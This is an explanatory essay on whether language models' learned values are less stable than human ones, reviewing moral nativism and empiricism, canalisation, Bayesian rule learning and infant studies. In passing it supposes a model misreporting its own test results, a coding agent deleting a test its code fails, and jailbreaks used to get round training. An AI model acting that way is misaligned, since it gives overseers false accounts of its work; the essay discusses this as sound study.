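# Does lacking innate moral machinery make learned AI values less stable than human ones?

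## What does it mean to call moral machinery innate, or values stable?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their values from the human writing on which developers first train them, and from later training that gives them the character of an assistant. People also learn much of their morality, from parents, peers and the society around them. But a long tradition in philosophy and psychology holds that evolution has also given children emotions, drives and learning biases that incline them towards some moral attitudes and away from others. Language models inherit nothing of this kind, which can easily suggest that their values must be less stable than a person's.

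Written out, that thought is an argument with four premises:

1. Human values are robust.
2. Inherited moral structure explains why they are robust.
3. Language models lack such structure.
4. Nothing else does its work for them.

If all four premises hold, language models' values are less stable than people's. But the argument is valid only if "robust" in the first premise means the same thing as "stable" in the conclusion, and each word has several possible meanings.

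Hardly anyone disputes premise 3. A language model has no genes and no body, and its makers do not build into it anything like an infant's distress at another infant's crying. The other premises are unsettled. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes challenges premise 1 in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, pointing out that people find it normal, and often good, for their values to change over the years. Moral nativists and moral empiricists disagree about premise 2. Nativists hold that some structure specific to morality develops in humans without learning, while empiricists credit general-purpose learning, emotion and culture. Nativists have been the majority. Prinz (2007), who disagrees with them, lists evolutionary ethicists, ethologists, developmental psychologists and social neuroscientists in *Is Morality Innate* among those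 who tend to think morality is part of human biology.

Language models make premise 4 harder to defend. Byrnes thinks much of human morality rests on an innate drive, meaning a genetically fixed reward that shapes later learning. This drive, which he calls Approval Reward, makes people feel rewarded when those they admire think well of them, or when they imagine this happening. Language models lack the drive, but they learn by imitating people who have it, so they behave to some extent as if they had it too. Pessimists answer that the imitation is fake or brittle and will break down as models grow more powerful. Byrnes does not claim to know who is right.

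### What counts as a value

For comparing people with models, a value is a pattern in what an agent judges, wants and does. Someone who values honesty thinks lying is wrong, wants to be truthful, and mostly tells the truth. Judgments, desires and actions usually agree, but they can conflict. A man may sincerely condemn lying and still lie to his wife about money. People can also want something without wanting to want it. Byrnes gives the example of candy, and the opposite example of homework, which a pupil may dislike but wish to like.

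In a model, judging is the verdict it gives on a case presented to it. Doing is how it behaves during a task, for instance whether it reports its own work accurately. Wanting is harder to define, and the safest reading is the outcome the model steers towards when several are possible, without assuming that it feels anything. A model might write a fine essay against deceit and then misreport the results of a test it has just run, and a questionnaire about its ethics would pick up only the views in the essay.

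Values also differ from preferences. Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers. According to Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, this practice assumes that preferences are concrete manifestations of values, an assumption that philosophers increasingly question. A user can prefer a flattering answer while valuing an honest one. Values also compete, so how an agent ranks them matters as much as which ones it holds. Two agents could both value honesty and kindness but disagree about whether to tell a friend that their haircut looks bad. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, object to tests that score a model one item at a time, because such tests miss how the model orders competing values as a system.

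### Three meanings of "innate"

By the 1890s, psychologists were complaining that "instinct" had too many meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) describes a survey in which Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson collected 26 proposed definitions of "innate" and found eight free of obvious flaws. Three meanings matter for the four-premise argument, and they affect premise 2 in quite different ways.

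Samuels (2002), in *Nativism in Cognitive Science*, treats an innate trait as a psychological primitive. Psychology can use the trait to explain other things, but no psychological process, such as perception, conditioning or inference, explains how the person acquired it. An unlearned discomfort at deceiving someone would count as innate, unlike a conviction that tax fraud is wrong. As Carruthers explains in *Innateness in Mind*, this definition would also count some effects of brain damage as innate, which can leave a patient believing that an impostor has replaced his wife. Samuels therefore adds that the trait must arise in the course of normal development. Critics reply that "normal" is no clearer than "innate". Carruthers prefers to use "innate" to mean simply "unlearned". On either definition, the basic learning mechanisms are innate, since all learning requires some mechanism to begin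 with. Empiricists accept this, but disagree with nativists about how many such mechanisms there are and how specialised they are.

*Innateness and Canalization* (Ariew, 1996) draws on developmental biology to define a trait as innate to the degree that its development is canalised. Ariew borrows the term from the biologist C. H. Waddington, who used it for development that can reach the same definite outcome despite some variation in the starting conditions or in what happens along the way. Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a surface cut by valleys. The deeper the valley, the harder the shake needed to knock the ball into the next one. Limbs are highly canalised. Ariew holds that learning a language is too, but that learning French is not, because it requires very particular surroundings. Waddington also showed that selection can deepen a valley. He exposed fruit-fly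 embryos to ether vapour, which gave some of them a second thorax, and bred from the flies that responded. After about twenty generations, some flies grew the second thorax without ether.

Canalisation is easy to confuse with heritability, the share of the variation in a population that genetic differences account for:

H² = V_G / V_P

where V_G is the genetic variance and V_P the total variance in the trait. Ariew shows that neither implies the other. In a hypothetical adoption study, children's IQ scores track those of their biological parents perfectly, so heritability is 1. Yet the children average twenty points above those parents and exactly match the adoptive parents' mean, so the environment has plainly made a difference. Thumbs show the reverse. Nearly everyone has them, and if the few who do not lost them to a drug their mothers took in pregnancy, the heritability of having thumbs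 is close to zero. A high heritability for some moral trait would therefore not show that the trait develops the same way whatever the upbringing.

If "innate" means "canalised", premise 2 is circular, because it explains a moral disposition's robust development by saying that it develops robustly. Ariew thinks canalisation does explain robustness, because it refers to a real developmental pathway. Others, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, reply that Waddington's valleys describe the pattern of development without explaining the mechanism. Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery also object that traits are canalised only with respect to particular influences. A male brown-headed cowbird's song depends little on the songs of other males but a good deal on his courtship with females, while a song sparrow's depends heavily on other males. Which song is more "innate" therefore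 depends on the influence being considered, and the same must be true of how robust a value is.

Moral psychologists have mostly adopted the third meaning. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) define innate as "organized in advance of experience", and borrow the psychologist Gary Marcus's image of a first draft that genes write and experience revises. They illustrate this with an experiment by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook on young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. After watching one video of an adult monkey recoiling from a plastic snake, the young monkeys feared it too. A video of an adult recoiling from plastic flowers had no effect. The monkeys learned their fear, but something had prepared them to learn to fear snakes and not flowers. Graham and colleagues expect morality to work similarly, so that children pick up vengefulness from a few examples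 but resist learning to love their enemies, even if they are taught to every Sunday for twenty years. Under this meaning, premise 2 could be false, because it claims that a first draft exists and that it explains why people's moral values end up similar.

Moral outcomes might be the same across different upbringings for reasons other than inherited moral structure. Mallon and Weinberg, in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, argue that Samuels's and Ariew's definitions of innateness are both too broad, because they include traits that develop everywhere but that no nativist would call innate. A standard example is the belief that water quenches thirst, which everyone learns. A ban on killing one's neighbours could in principle be similar, because any group has to teach it in order to last.

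None of the three meanings implies that an innate trait cannot change in an adult. Carruthers calls it a fallacy to equate "innate" with "unalterable". Bitter tastes are innately aversive, yet people come to enjoy them. Graham and colleagues allow that experience keeps revising the draft in adulthood, though less than in childhood. Mameli and Bateson's eight candidate definitions list insensitivity to certain changes during development separately from insensitivity to certain changes after it. They are right to separate the two, because a trait can have either without the other. Babies begin to smile at five or six weeks almost regardless of circumstances, and social life then reshapes the smile a great deal. A young bird has to learn which animal is its parent, but later experience hardly changes what it has learned. The bird is the more difficult case for the four-premise argument, because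 what it learned is now more stable than the baby's unlearned smile.

People may conflate innateness with stability partly because of the ordinary concept of innateness. Samuels (2016), in *The Concept of Innateness as an Object of Empirical Enquiry*, reviews studies in which Griffiths and his collaborators gave people varying descriptions of a bird's song and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, their agreement that it was innate. People agreed more when the song didn't depend on what the bird heard when young. Whether all males of the species sang alike mattered less, and whether the song had a function hardly mattered. These results fit a habit of hearing "innate" as "fixed", but they are only suggestive because, as Samuels notes, the experiments tested what leads people to call a trait innate, not what they then infer from the label.

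### How a language model comes by its values

A language model is a neural network: a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of setting them. The developers begin with random weights and a vast collection of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then compares this forecast with the token that actually follows, and computes a penalty, or loss:

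L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the network gave it based on everything before it. The loss is almost zero when the network confidently predicts the correct token, and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. The program works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text.

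The formula has no term for right and wrong. But human writing is full of praise, blame, excuses and remorse, so a network has to learn what people approve of and condemn to predict it well. It also has to learn everything else people write, so a pretrained model can continue an honest woman's letter or a swindler's, depending on which it is given.

Post-training turns the pretrained model, which can imitate many kinds of text, into an assistant with a particular character. Developers usually train the model to imitate examples of good replies. They also have people or other models compare pairs of replies, then adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scores well. Some developers write principles of conduct and have a model grade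 replies against them. If an assistant is reliably honest, much of that reliability comes from post-training, though it relies on a concept of honesty the model learned in pretraining.

After that the weights usually stay fixed. A model in use can respond to what it reads during a conversation, sometimes so well that it seems to have learned something, but the text sits in its context (the material it can take into account at one time) and doesn't change the weights. The effect ends with the conversation unless the product saves notes and feeds them back in later. Humans have no such division between training and use, because experience keeps changing their brains. The forum post *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that this difference makes a developer's task easier in one respect, because a model without lasting memory needs to stay aligned only until its context resets. That advantage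 is smaller for assistants that keep notes and work on a single task for hours.

### Five kinds of stability

Canalisation describes stability across different upbringings. Suppose one girl's parents punish every fib and another's lie to landlords and tax inspectors, yet at thirty both women think it wrong to deceive a friend. Their honesty is stable in this sense. The counterpart in models is stability across training data. Suppose two developers start from different random weights and different mixtures of text, and both end up with a model that will not deceive its users. If both aimed at honesty in post-training, this result shows only that they had the same aim, even though it looks like canalisation. A cleaner test would train one model many times on altered data, but that is too expensive with the largest models.

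Another kind of stability is persistence over time. A woman who at twenty-five returns extra change to a cashier may or may not do so at sixty. A model with fixed weights has this kind of stability almost automatically, because the same file, run next year under the same conditions, gives the same spread of answers. For models, the question of persistence is interesting only over a long working session or between successive versions sold under one name. It is not obvious that those versions are one agent whose values could have persisted.

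Stability can also mean acting on one's values under pressure. Suppose an accountant who has never falsified a figure hears that her firm will close unless the quarter looks better. If she gives in, her values need not have changed; she may still think falsifying figures is wrong and feel ashamed of doing it. For a model, the pressure might be a user who insists, a business customer's instruction to conceal a fault in a product, or a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round the model's training. Researchers can return a model to exactly the same state and pressure it in a thousand different ways, which they can't do with a person. They can therefore detect a lie that a model tells once in a thousand trials, while the same lie would go unnoticed in most people. Comparisons of models and people have to allow for this difference.

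Suppose instead that the accountant moves to a sales department where everyone is slightly dishonest, and stays ten years. Whether she remains honest depends on how stable her values are under further learning. The nearest equivalent in a model is fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, such as a company's sales calls. The weights behind the model's honesty aren't separate from those behind its grammar or its knowledge of geography, and fine-tuning can change any of them. The accountant will change slowly, and she can notice how the job is affecting her and resign, whereas a model doesn't choose its training data.

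Last, a value may or may not extend to cases unlike those in which the agent learned it. Children learn honesty mostly as a rule against saying false things. Later they encounter misleading true statements, charts with a doctored axis, and the chance to sell a damp house without mentioning the damp. A model that has learned to answer questions truthfully in conversation may later write software unsupervised, where honesty means not deleting a test that its code fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base part of their pessimism about AI on failures to extend in this way, arguing that drives that look harmless on familiar inputs could become catastrophic on unfamiliar ones in more powerful systems. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, takes the worry seriously but thinks it is less severe for moderately capable systems, since nobody needs to give them long-range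 goals that would be safe to pursue at any intensity. A failure to extend can look like instability even when the value has not changed. A man who never lies but sells a damp house without mentioning the damp still has the honesty he learned as a child, which only ruled out false statements.

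## What do nativists and empiricists say humans are born with?

Nativists and empiricists agree that babies inherit some equipment for learning. Carruthers points out that much of it is specialised, since the eyes, the ears and the sense of hunger each pick up one kind of information. Insects have specialised equipment too. A Saharan desert ant wanders until it finds food, then walks straight back to its nest because it has kept a running total of its turns and steps. It doesn't have to learn how to do this calculation, only where the food is. Moral nativists think children have some equipment of this sort for right and wrong, while moral empiricists think children learn right from wrong without it.

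Nativists and empiricists both have to explain why societies' moral rules are alike in some ways and different in others. *Intuitive ethics* (Haidt and Joseph, 2004) describes how their explanations differ. Empiricists say cultures resemble each other because they all have to divide resources, care for children and settle disputes, and have often found similar solutions. Nativists say evolution has built ideas about fairness, harm and respect for authority into the mind, so children in any reasonable environment will develop these ideas even if no adult teaches them. On this view, cultures differ in how they apply the ideas. Most writers on the subject take a position somewhere in between.

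In *Is Morality Innate*, Prinz uses animals to show that some innate traits are more flexible than others. Many insect behaviours are fixed. Blue-headed wrasses, a kind of fish, can take two forms, and the largest female in a harem turns into a male when the male that leads it dies. A starling can learn the songs of many other birds, but it uses an ability that evolved for learning songs. Prinz contrasts these animals with pigeons that the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained to play toy pianos, using rewards that could have taught them almost anything. He also mentions circus fleas, which seem to play catch because their trainer has coated the ball in a chemical that they instinctively push away. Most nativists think morality is like the wrasse's sex change or the starling's song learning, but Prinz thinks it is more like the piano playing and the game of catch, which don't come from abilities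 that evolved for those purposes.

### A moral grammar

John Mikhail, Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser make the strongest claim about what children are born with. They take their model from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that children could not learn a language from so little teaching unless they inherited a faculty for it. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) describe the grammar in such a faculty as a set of principles for growing a language. Speakers follow these principles without being able to state them. Mikhail, Dwyer and Hauser think people also inherit principles for judging actions, which they likewise follow without being able to state.

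On Mikhail's account, someone judging an action first works out who did what, what it caused, and which effects were the agent's goal, which were means to it, and which were side effects. They then apply moral principles to that analysis. One of these principles resembles the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means of doing it. Most people would let a bystander divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Most would not let him push a large man in front of the trolley to stop it, even though this would also kill one person and save five. The large man's body is the means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the other track is a side effect. Many people who judge the two cases differently cannot say why, which a grammar that works unconsciously would explain.

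Culture still plays a role. In Chomsky's theory, children inherit the option of putting prepositions before or after nouns, and the language they hear determines which order they learn. A society might similarly determine whose life the rule against killing protects and what excuses a killing, while the underlying principles stay the same everywhere.

### Too little evidence to learn from

Moral grammarians rely mainly on an argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children end up knowing more than their experience could have taught them. The difference between doing harm and allowing it illustrates the argument. A boy who knocks over his sister's tower has broken a rule. If he watches the dog knock it over and does nothing, most people would say he hasn't broken a rule, or at least not the same one. Children appear to see rules this way too.

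1. Children come to treat many rules as forbidding an action, but not as forbidding a failure to prevent the same outcome.
2. What they see and hear also fits other rules. If adults only ever scold a boy for things he did, the scoldings fit a rule against doing harm, but they fit a rule against both doing and allowing it as well.
3. A general-purpose learner would have no reason to choose the narrower rule.
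4. Yet children reliably choose it.
5. So something unlearned, and specific to morality, guides their choice.

Even if the first four steps are true, the fifth doesn't follow from them. Whatever guides the child might be unlearned but not specific to morality. A general preference for simple explanations, for instance, would help her learn about the weather as much as about right and wrong.

Dwyer argues similarly from the difference between moral rules, such as the one against hitting, and conventional ones, such as the one against wearing pyjamas to school. Children begin to tell these apart between the ages of two and three, although parents don't explain the difference and punish breaches of both. Prinz replies that children get plenty of evidence of the difference. Parents tend to respond to a moral breach with a show of power and talk of rights, and to a conventional one with reasoning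 and talk of social order. Researchers have found such differences in Japan and India as well as in the West. Other children also react differently to the two, laughing at a boy in pyjamas but getting furious with one who starts fights.

A nativist could answer that a girl who has learned not to bully hasn't thereby learned that axe murder or embezzlement is wrong. Prinz thinks that "don't harm others", which adults do tell children, covers a great many new cases. He predicts that children will guess adults' values badly where no such principle helps, as with rules about sex and rank. He accepts the form of the poverty of the stimulus argument, but he knows of no moral inference that children reliably make without enough instruction, and he asks nativists to supply one.

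A child raised without any moral teaching would be a more direct test, but nobody could ethically arrange one. The nearest case Prinz discusses is Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799. After Victor did well in a lesson, his teacher, Jean-Marc Itard, dragged him towards a dark closet where he had once been confined. Victor, who usually submitted to punishments he had earned, fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard was delighted and declared that the boy had a sense of justice. But Itard had long punished Victor for stealing, so the boy had already had some moral teaching. His reaction also may not have required a sense of justice, since rats can turn violent too when they are punished instead of given an expected reward.

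### The statistical reply

The philosopher Shaun Nichols rejects step 3. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, he, Kumar and colleagues argue that a general-purpose learner has a reason to choose the narrower rule, based on what they call the size principle. When two hypotheses fit the evidence and one covers only part of what the other covers, each example that falls inside the narrower one makes it more probable. People seem to learn words this way. Someone who hears a new word used for three Dalmatians in a row will guess that it means Dalmatians, because if it meant dogs in general, another breed would probably have appeared among the examples.

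*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend on the telephone picks one die from a set of dice with six to ten sides, rolls it twelve times, and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could do this, but a six-sided die rolls below six with probability 5/6 and a ten-sided die with probability 5/10. Over twelve rolls, the evidence therefore favours the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)¹², or about 460 to 1.

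Now suppose a girl is considering two rules about toys. The narrow rule forbids breaking them. The wide rule forbids both breaking them and letting them break, and half of its violations are of each kind. She sees adults object to five violations, and all five are acts of breaking. Under the narrow rule every violation has to be an act, so the probability of this evidence is 1. Under the wide rule each violation had an even chance of being an act, so the probability is (½)⁵, or 1/32. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

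P(narrow | 5 acts) / P(wide | 5 acts) = P(narrow) / P(wide) × 1 / (½)⁵ = P(narrow) / P(wide) × 32

If she began with no preference, she should now think the narrow rule 32 times as likely as the wide one. If she began by thinking the wide rule four times as likely, she should still favour the narrow one by 8 to 1. If an adult then scolds her brother for letting the dog chew a doll, the narrow rule no longer fits, and she should switch to the wide one.

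*Learning social rules* (2016) reports experiments that support this pattern. People who saw only violations in which someone's action caused an outcome extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to failures to prevent an outcome. Nichols also applies the principle to means and side effects. The harms a person intends are among the harms she foresees, so a child who hears complaints only about intended harms has reason to think the rule covers only those.

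The 32 to 1 ratio assumes that the five violations are a random draw from everything the rule forbids. But adults might notice broken toys more readily than toys someone could have saved. If acts make up nine in ten of the violations that adults with the wide rule remark on, the evidence favours the narrow rule by only 1/(0.9)⁵, or about 1.7 to 1. May reports that recordings of conversations with children suggest adults often tell them only what they should or shouldn't do. The recordings don't show whether adults would have mentioned allowings if the rule covered them, which affects how strongly the examples favour the narrow rule.

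The girl also considered only two rules. She could have considered narrower ones, such as a rule against breaking toys on weekdays, or against breaking precisely those five toys. The size principle on its own would favour the narrowest rule that fits, which would poorly predict what her parents will say about other days or other toys. To learn well, she has to start with some idea of which rules are worth considering, and she has to be able to tell what people do from what they allow. Nativists can fairly say that Nichols presupposes both without explaining them, but neither needs to be moral. A child who understands that people cause some events and merely watch others can already tell doing from allowing, and she needs that distinction to learn how doors and taps work.

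One result seemed harder for empiricists to explain. In one of these experiments, people inferred a rule about acts alone from a single violation, although on the assumptions above one violation favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. An innate bias towards rules about acts would explain this. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose instead that people have learned an "overhypothesis", a generalisation about what rules are usually like. Someone who has opened ten bags of marbles and found only one colour in each needs to see just one marble from the eleventh to guess the colour of the rest. Similarly, most of the rules people encounter as they grow up concern acts, so they expect a new rule to concern acts too. This explains why adults infer such a rule from one example, though the same inference would be harder to explain in a young child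 who had not yet learned many rules.

Nativists object that Nichols has shown only how children could learn moral rules, not how they do. They claim that such learning is unlikely given the facts of development, not that it is logically impossible. They also think moral knowledge is much more complicated than a choice between two rules, because a moral grammar has to represent ends, means, side effects and kinds of wrong all at once. Some opponents of nativism share part of this worry. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, agrees with Nichols that people learn morality by general means but denies that they are Bayesian learners. May adds that many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are omissions, and that a full theory also has to explain how people learn the rules against them.

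The reply removes the poverty argument's main support. Step 3 was a claim about every general-purpose learner, so one plausible learner that prefers the narrower rule is enough to refute it. Nativists now need evidence about what children hear and which mistakes they make.

### Foundations, biases and quick learning

Haidt and Joseph think children are born with less than a moral grammar. They noticed that scholars' lists of the kinds of moral rule found across cultures keep returning to four topics: suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity. They suggest that people have an innate module, a specialised piece of mental machinery, for each topic, and that each module works through its own emotions: compassion for suffering, respect and resentment in hierarchies, anger and guilt over cheating, and disgust at impurity. Each society decides what counts as impure or who outranks whom, and may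 care much more about one topic than another. This theory is the basis for the idea that people are born with a first draft of morality, which experience revises.

The list of foundations is easy to extend, which is a weakness. Dungan and Young (2011) note that the theory's supporters added liberty as a sixth foundation because the others did not describe libertarians' attitudes well, not because they had found a new mental mechanism or a new evolutionary reason for one. If the foundations really are separate modules, Dungan and Young argue, we might expect judgments about purity to follow different rules from judgments about harm. Without evidence of such differences, the foundations may only be a useful way to sort moral opinions.

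Other nativists think culture supplies most of the content of norms, while innate biases favor some norms over others. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, propose an innate psychological architecture for norms. Roughly, one part picks up the rules of the surrounding group, and another makes people want to follow those rules and punish anyone who breaks them. The rules can be almost anything, but some spread more easily than others. Rex (2016) calls such theories epidemiological because they treat evolved features of the mind as biases in how norms arise and pass from person to person. For example, a ban on something people already find revolting is easy to remember and teach. Over many generations, such a slight advantage can make a rule common, even if no child is born with it.

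Nichols defended a version of this view before he turned to statistical learning. He looked at the rules in a sixteenth-century book of manners by Erasmus and found that those forbidding disgusting acts were more likely than the rest to have survived into modern etiquette. An empiricist can accept this finding, because the rules concern manners, and disgust has many uses outside morality. But it shows how an inherited emotion could shape a culture's rules without the rules themselves being inherited.

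Carruthers argues that what people inherit is mostly a way of learning values: biases about how to learn from others, and emotional learning mechanisms that let them take on their culture's values quickly. When writers on cultural evolution discuss such biases, they often mean tendencies to copy the majority or successful people. Emotional learning can work without rules or punishment. A girl who sees her grandmother's contempt for a neighbour who cheats at cards, for example, may soon feel contempt for cheats herself. Carruthers sums up human nature as "culture-enabling nature". His case combines three kinds of evidence, none of which would be enough alone: that natural selection would probably have favoured a trait, that it emerges in people across very different conditions, and that it appears in infancy, before there has been much opportunity to learn it.

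### Morality without a moral inheritance

Prinz holds that someone has a moral attitude to stealing only if she would feel guilt or shame at stealing and would blame others for it. He also expects a mature moralist to object when the victim is a stranger. He finds no good evidence that people inherit any attitude of this kind, but he thinks they inherit four ingredients of one. They have ordinary emotions, which parents can attach to misdeeds by punishing a child or withdrawing affection. They have emotions about emotions, so a man can feel guilty about not feeling guilty. They can take another person's point of view, which lets them feel angry on a stranger's behalf. And they have preferences that are not yet moral, such as an inclination to return favours. Prinz thinks every society combines these ingredients into some morality because it has to stop its cleverer members from taking advantage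 of the rest. He compares morality to religion, which appears everywhere, though most researchers think religion is a by-product of other abilities.

Prinz and Nichols are both empiricists now, but they disagree about how children learn moral rules. Prinz thinks they learn through emotional conditioning. Nichols thinks parents mostly tell children the rules, and that it would be cruel to use reward and punishment when telling them is enough. May suspects that children need both, because parents who say "don't lie" seldom list the exceptions. A boy might learn that white lies are acceptable when he tells one and nobody minds, or when he finds out that his aunt lied about liking his drawings and it doesn't bother him much.

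The philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees with nativists that moral thinking develops robustly and is probably an adaptation. But he thinks adults make it robust by organising the world in which children learn. An apprentice carpenter learns joinery through simple jobs, with good tools and someone to stop him before he ruins the wood, rather than by studying finished chairs. Children likewise get stories with villains, games with turns, and chores they can manage. In replies that the National Humanities Center (2010) published, Sterelny also doubts that modules could explain much. He argues that they are supposed to explain why some thinking is fast and independent of the rest, and that the more data and parts they share, the less they can explain it. He thinks modular nativists also have trouble explaining explicit moral judgment. People state principles, argue about them and teach them, and a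 set of unconscious modules leaves it unclear what purpose this serves.

Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, separates two things that are usually both called learning. "Nurture" is what a child finds out by dealing with the world directly, and "culture" is what the child learns from other people who already know it. For example, West African children learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc until it is safe to eat. A child who tried to find the method alone would almost certainly die of cyanide poisoning first. Heyes has argued that language and imitation are "cognitive gadgets", mental skills that people assemble from old inherited parts by learning from one another. In her account, cultural selection has improved these skills over generations. Morality might have a similar history. Groups with workable moral beliefs could pass them on more successfully,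 without any genetic change.

Heyes read the literature to find out whether morality is a gadget and reports that she couldn't, partly because researchers so often treat early development as a sign of innateness, although infants learn a great deal very quickly. She also complains that models and laboratory experiments show only how children could learn morality, and asks for more observation of children at home. On this point she agrees with Nichols's nativist critics. Heyes (2023) disputes the view that the mental processes behind norms are both genetically inherited and specific to norms. Her objection would apply to Sripada and Stich's architecture.

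### Are any moral rules universal?

Prinz thinks a nativist who argues from universal rules has to show that the rules exist, that nothing else explains them well, and that the machinery behind them is specific to morality. The obvious candidate is a rule against harm, but societies have allowed harm for punishment, conquest, beauty and fun. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, for example, a boy once became a man by beheading an innocent person from the next village, and women cheered when he came home. Prinz therefore concludes that the supposed rule amounts to "harm when and only when the pros outweigh the cons", which isn't a rule about harm because one could say the same of any action.

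This argument is too quick, because a rule can have an open-ended list of exceptions and still determine who has to explain himself. If a man hits his neighbour, people will want to know why, but they won't ask for a reason if he waves. Prinz would need to show that in some societies hitting and waving call for equally little explanation. Headhunting doesn't show this, because the Ilongot boy had a reason that everyone around him recognised. Prinz's stronger point is that any society has to teach such a rule to last, which would explain why the rule is universal without assuming that it is innate.

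Incest seems a better case for nativists, because inbreeding is harmful and most societies avoid sex within the immediate family. Prinz cites a survey by Nancy Thornhill in which only 44% of societies had a taboo against it. He infers that people inherit an aversion, and that culture has to add the shame and punishment that turn it into a moral rule. People also feel disgust at rotten food, but they don't blame someone for eating it by accident. Prinz's inference is reasonable but not secure, because a society may have no stated rule against something that hardly anyone does, and its members might still be outraged if someone did it. Counting taboos doesn't distinguish these societies from ones whose members wouldn't mind.

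Nativists also answer that the universals are abstract. Perhaps everyone inherits a template such as "don't harm x, unless P", and culture fills in who x is and what P allows. Prinz objects that a wrasse has two settings, whereas there seem to be countless ways to fill in the template. He also thinks children could learn the broad categories. For example, a society that wants to stop people spitting can point out how much spitting resembles things that already disgust everyone, and then shame those who do it. If it does the same for a few other habits, it has built a domain of purity from an emotion that evolved for something else. Another problem for nativists is that the more culture fills in, the less the template explains about what anyone believes.

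The claim that humans are born with moral biases is more defensible, because a bias makes some rules more common without making any universal. A few societies where siblings marry wouldn't refute it. But it may be impossible to refute, since empiricists also expect useful rules to be common. To tell the views apart, researchers would have to compare rules that are equally useful but differ in emotional appeal, and see which ones spread. The etiquette evidence is a small start. Yet Prinz also thinks humans inherit emotions and preferences that make some rules easier to build than others. He and the defenders of biases agree about most of what a baby is born with, and disagree mainly about whether to call any of it moral.

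### How robust should values be?

If people inherit a moral grammar, the basic structure of their judgments should survive almost any ordinary upbringing. It should also extend well to new cases, as speakers of a language understand sentences they have never heard. The grammar gives less reason to expect good conduct under pressure, because someone can judge correctly that pushing a stranger off a bridge is wrong and still do it for money. It also wouldn't determine whom the rules protect, if society decides that.

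If people are born with moral foundations, their main moral concerns should stay the same while the importance of each changes. Someone may care less about purity at fifty than at twenty, but should find it hard to stop caring about suffering. Biases in transmission act on populations instead. Over centuries, rules that fit people's emotions should survive while those that conflict with them fade, but one person brought up on an unusual rule might keep it all her life.

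On Carruthers' view, the robust trait is the ability to adopt whatever values the group has. Children should acquire local values quickly and feel them strongly, so values should look very steady within a settled community. If a child moves to another community early enough, the same ability should change her values. Innate learning machinery can therefore make a person's values less constant if the people around her change.

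Nichols's account suggests that learners will keep a rule as long as the evidence supports it and revise it when the evidence changes. May finds this hopeful because it means people aren't stuck with a fixed moral grammar and can learn to apply their rules more inclusively. A community could also teach them to apply the rules less inclusively. Prinz likewise calls morality a flexible tool that people can improve. On his view, a value should last while parents, friends and institutions keep attaching the right emotions to it, and weaken when they stop.

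Sterelny's view is the strongest challenge to the premise that inherited moral structure explains why human values are robust. If he is right, children from very different homes develop a working moral sense because adults everywhere arrange for it, so much of the robustness comes from the child's surroundings. Without the stories, the chores and the adults who step in, moral development should go badly even though the child's genes are the same.

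If morality is a gadget in Heyes's sense, it would be even more vulnerable. A method for preparing manioc can last for centuries and then disappear in one generation if nobody teaches it. Even reactions that look built in may be easy to retrain. Heyes describes an experiment by Basil Englis and colleagues in which people played a game that paired seeing a smile with grimacing and seeing a grimace with smiling. After only 16 pairings, their facial muscles tended to respond to other people's expressions with the opposite expression. Changing a facial reaction is very different from changing someone's opinion about cruelty. But if fellow feeling depends on learned associations like these, it should stay stable mainly because everyday experience keeps reinforcing them.

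## What do infants, brain injuries, twins and cultures show about inherited morality?

If children build their fellow feeling out of everyday experience, as Heyes suspects, very young babies should have little of it. Nativists expect some sign of it before babies have had time to learn much. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, tested babies of six and ten months. The babies watched a puppet try and fail to climb a steep hill. In some scenes a helper puppet pushed the climber up, and in others a hinderer pushed it back down. Once the babies' interest in these alternating scenes dropped, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies also preferred a helper to a neutral puppet, and a neutral puppet to a hinderer, so they seemed both to like helpers and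 to dislike hinderers.

The three researchers took this as evidence that humans evolved to judge others by how they treat third parties. Hamlin (2013), in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, described a stronger possibility, an innate moral core that would stay essentially intact throughout life and limit how later experience could shape a person's morality. This is very close to the premise that inherited moral structure explains why human values are robust. The infant evidence for that premise depends on whether babies really do prefer helpers and, if they do, on what kind of preference it is.

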